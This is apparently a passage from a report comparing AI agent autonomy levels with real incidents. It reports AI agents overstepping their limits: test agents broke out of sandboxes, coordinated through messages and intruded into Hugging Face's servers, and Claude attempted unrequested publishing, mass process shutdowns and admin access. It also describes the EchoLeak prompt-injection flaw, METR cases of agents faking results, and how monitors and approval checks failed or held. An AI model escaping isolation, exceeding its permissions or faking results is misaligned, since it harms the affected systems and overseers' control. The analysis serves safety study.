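Even a setting that requires approval is weak evidence of how carefully people check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

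Anthropic tested approval more directly by having a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, where a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The table is calculated from the published totals.

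| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Automated check blocked | 800 | 137 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An employee who approves 200 refunds a day at the support desk would pass 50 requests before lunch.

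The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also benefits when customers leave its agents running longer. Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

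In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Unless users chose otherwise, a program now made most of the checks that people used to make, though the loop and its level stayed the same. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### EchoLeak: a leak without an agent loop

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's documents and messages. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw, later named EchoLeak, that let an outsider's text make Copilot expose private data. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could work without the employee doing anything. Aim Security reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

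SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes Copilot as a retrieval-augmented generation tool, meaning software that finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. On Hugging Face's ladder, this would be a simple processor (no stars) if code always runs the search, or a tool call (two stars) if the model decides whether to search. Copilot's other features may rank higher, but the flaw didn't require a model that runs a long series of actions.

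Copilot could reach a lot of data despite its modest level. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, chats, stored files and internal documents. Copilot was built to respect each employee's permissions, which protect one employee's files from other employees but don't help when an outsider's text influences a model using the employee's own access. Willison (2025) attributes the flaw to a combination he has seen in a dozen products: private data, exposure to hostile text and a way for data to leave. Copilot lacked a limit that kept these three separate.

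Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw outside research, according to SC Media, and Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* also reports no evidence of attacks. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. A company that judged Copilot by its level would have expected it to be easy to control. The company would have learned more from a list of what Copilot could read and where its answers could send data.

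### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in these tests broke out of their isolated environments and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' environment included a command line, Python and a way to install software packages, so they were code agents. They would have three stars on Hugging Face's ladder and be at Level 3 on NVIDIA's security ladder.

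By design, each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access or any means of contacting the others. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for software packages that had internet access, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

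METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, issued about a tenth of all assignments. OpenAI had set up separate agents, but they organised themselves into a multi-agent system. A ladder rates the program a developer wrote, so its rating would not have reflected this change.

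The tests lacked several limits besides isolation. OpenAI had left off its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it hadn't extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that people also had chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity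 on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

Afterwards OpenAI began building stricter sandboxes and network barriers. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The model still chooses its next step under all of these changes.

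### How much did the agents' level matter?

OpenAI later reran this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. It reports that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100, which would make break-ins rarer but still possible. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that agents at much the same level can behave very differently.

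The task also made a large difference. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the message exchange.

Still, the agents' level mattered. A chain of three fixed calls couldn't have carried out an intrusion in which each step depended on what the last one had found. EchoLeak needed an outsider to find and exploit the weakness, while OpenAI's agents found the weaknesses themselves. A developer who gives a capable model a loop and a command line has to assume it may test the limits placed on it. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' concern about systems that write and run code, although the model's ability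 and persistence also mattered.

Controls sometimes stop high-level agents from exceeding their limits. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude was about to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. In another, it tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, it requested full administrative control when the task needed only permission to read billing data. In each case, Claude then found a safer way or asked the user. Anthropic chose these examples for a product announcement, so they show that such a check can work, but not how often it does.

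| | EchoLeak | Hugging Face intrusion | Actions blocked at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely level | Simple processor or tool call | Code agent | Multi-step or code agent |
| What the system could reach | An employee's messages and files | Other companies' systems, through a shared service | Internal files, computing clusters and cloud accounts |
| Decisive limit | No separation between outsiders' text, private data and a way out | Isolation failed and monitoring was absent | The automated check held |
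| Known harm | None | Intrusion and loss of private data | None |

### Why incidents give no harm rate for each level

Calculating how often systems at each level cause harm requires both the number of harmful events and the number of systems or runs at that level. Suppose reports describe 30 incidents with agent loops and 10 with routers. If companies run 1,000 of each, the incident rate for loops is three times the rate for routers. But if they run 10,000 loops and 1,000 routers, the rate for routers is more than three times as high as the rate for loops. The reported counts may also be incomplete. If half of all loop incidents become public but only one in twenty router incidents does, the true totals are 60 loop incidents and 200 router incidents.

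Nobody knows how many systems are at each level. Anthropic can't see how its customers' programs are built or reliably link their separate requests into runs, so it studied 998,481 individual tool calls. Its own model classified 80% of them as coming from agents with some kind of safeguard and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. But an agent that makes a hundred calls counts a hundred times as much as a router that makes one, so these figures can't be converted into a number of systems.

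Incident collections have gaps as well. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public databases and ended with 695 incidents, after checking each candidate against news links and source reports and excluding systems that didn't meet its definition of an agent. The collection can show how agents fail, but it covers only incidents that became public and probably leaves out many systems at the lowest levels.

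Counting incidents also requires separating weaknesses from harm. SecurityWeek and SC Media wrote in headlines that EchoLeak "enabled" the theft or removal of data, although nobody is known to have taken any. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates the two by recording how an event became public and whether anyone suffered the reported consequence. By its definitions, EchoLeak would be a responsible disclosure without realised harm, and the Hugging Face intrusion would be a safety failure with realised harm.

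The registry's autonomy ratings still wouldn't give a rate for each ladder level, because they record the most independent action a system took during the event, not the design its developer chose. An agent that does something dramatic may therefore get a higher rating than an identical agent that fails quietly, which would make high autonomy look more dangerous than it is.

Companies also decide much of what becomes public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. In its own report, METR acknowledges that investigators might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It says this concern affected some of its drafting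 and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

Even the Hugging Face investigation covered only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR says the permitted period began on 26 June, but nearly everything it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The public account of the warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The two reports also differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test would score them.

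Even complete records wouldn't isolate the effect of level, because higher-level systems often have stronger models and more permissions. The Hugging Face intrusion combined a highly capable research model, a command line, missing safeguards and a test whose task was to break into systems. Anyone using a rate based on such cases to judge the effect of level would attribute the effects of all of these to the agents' level.
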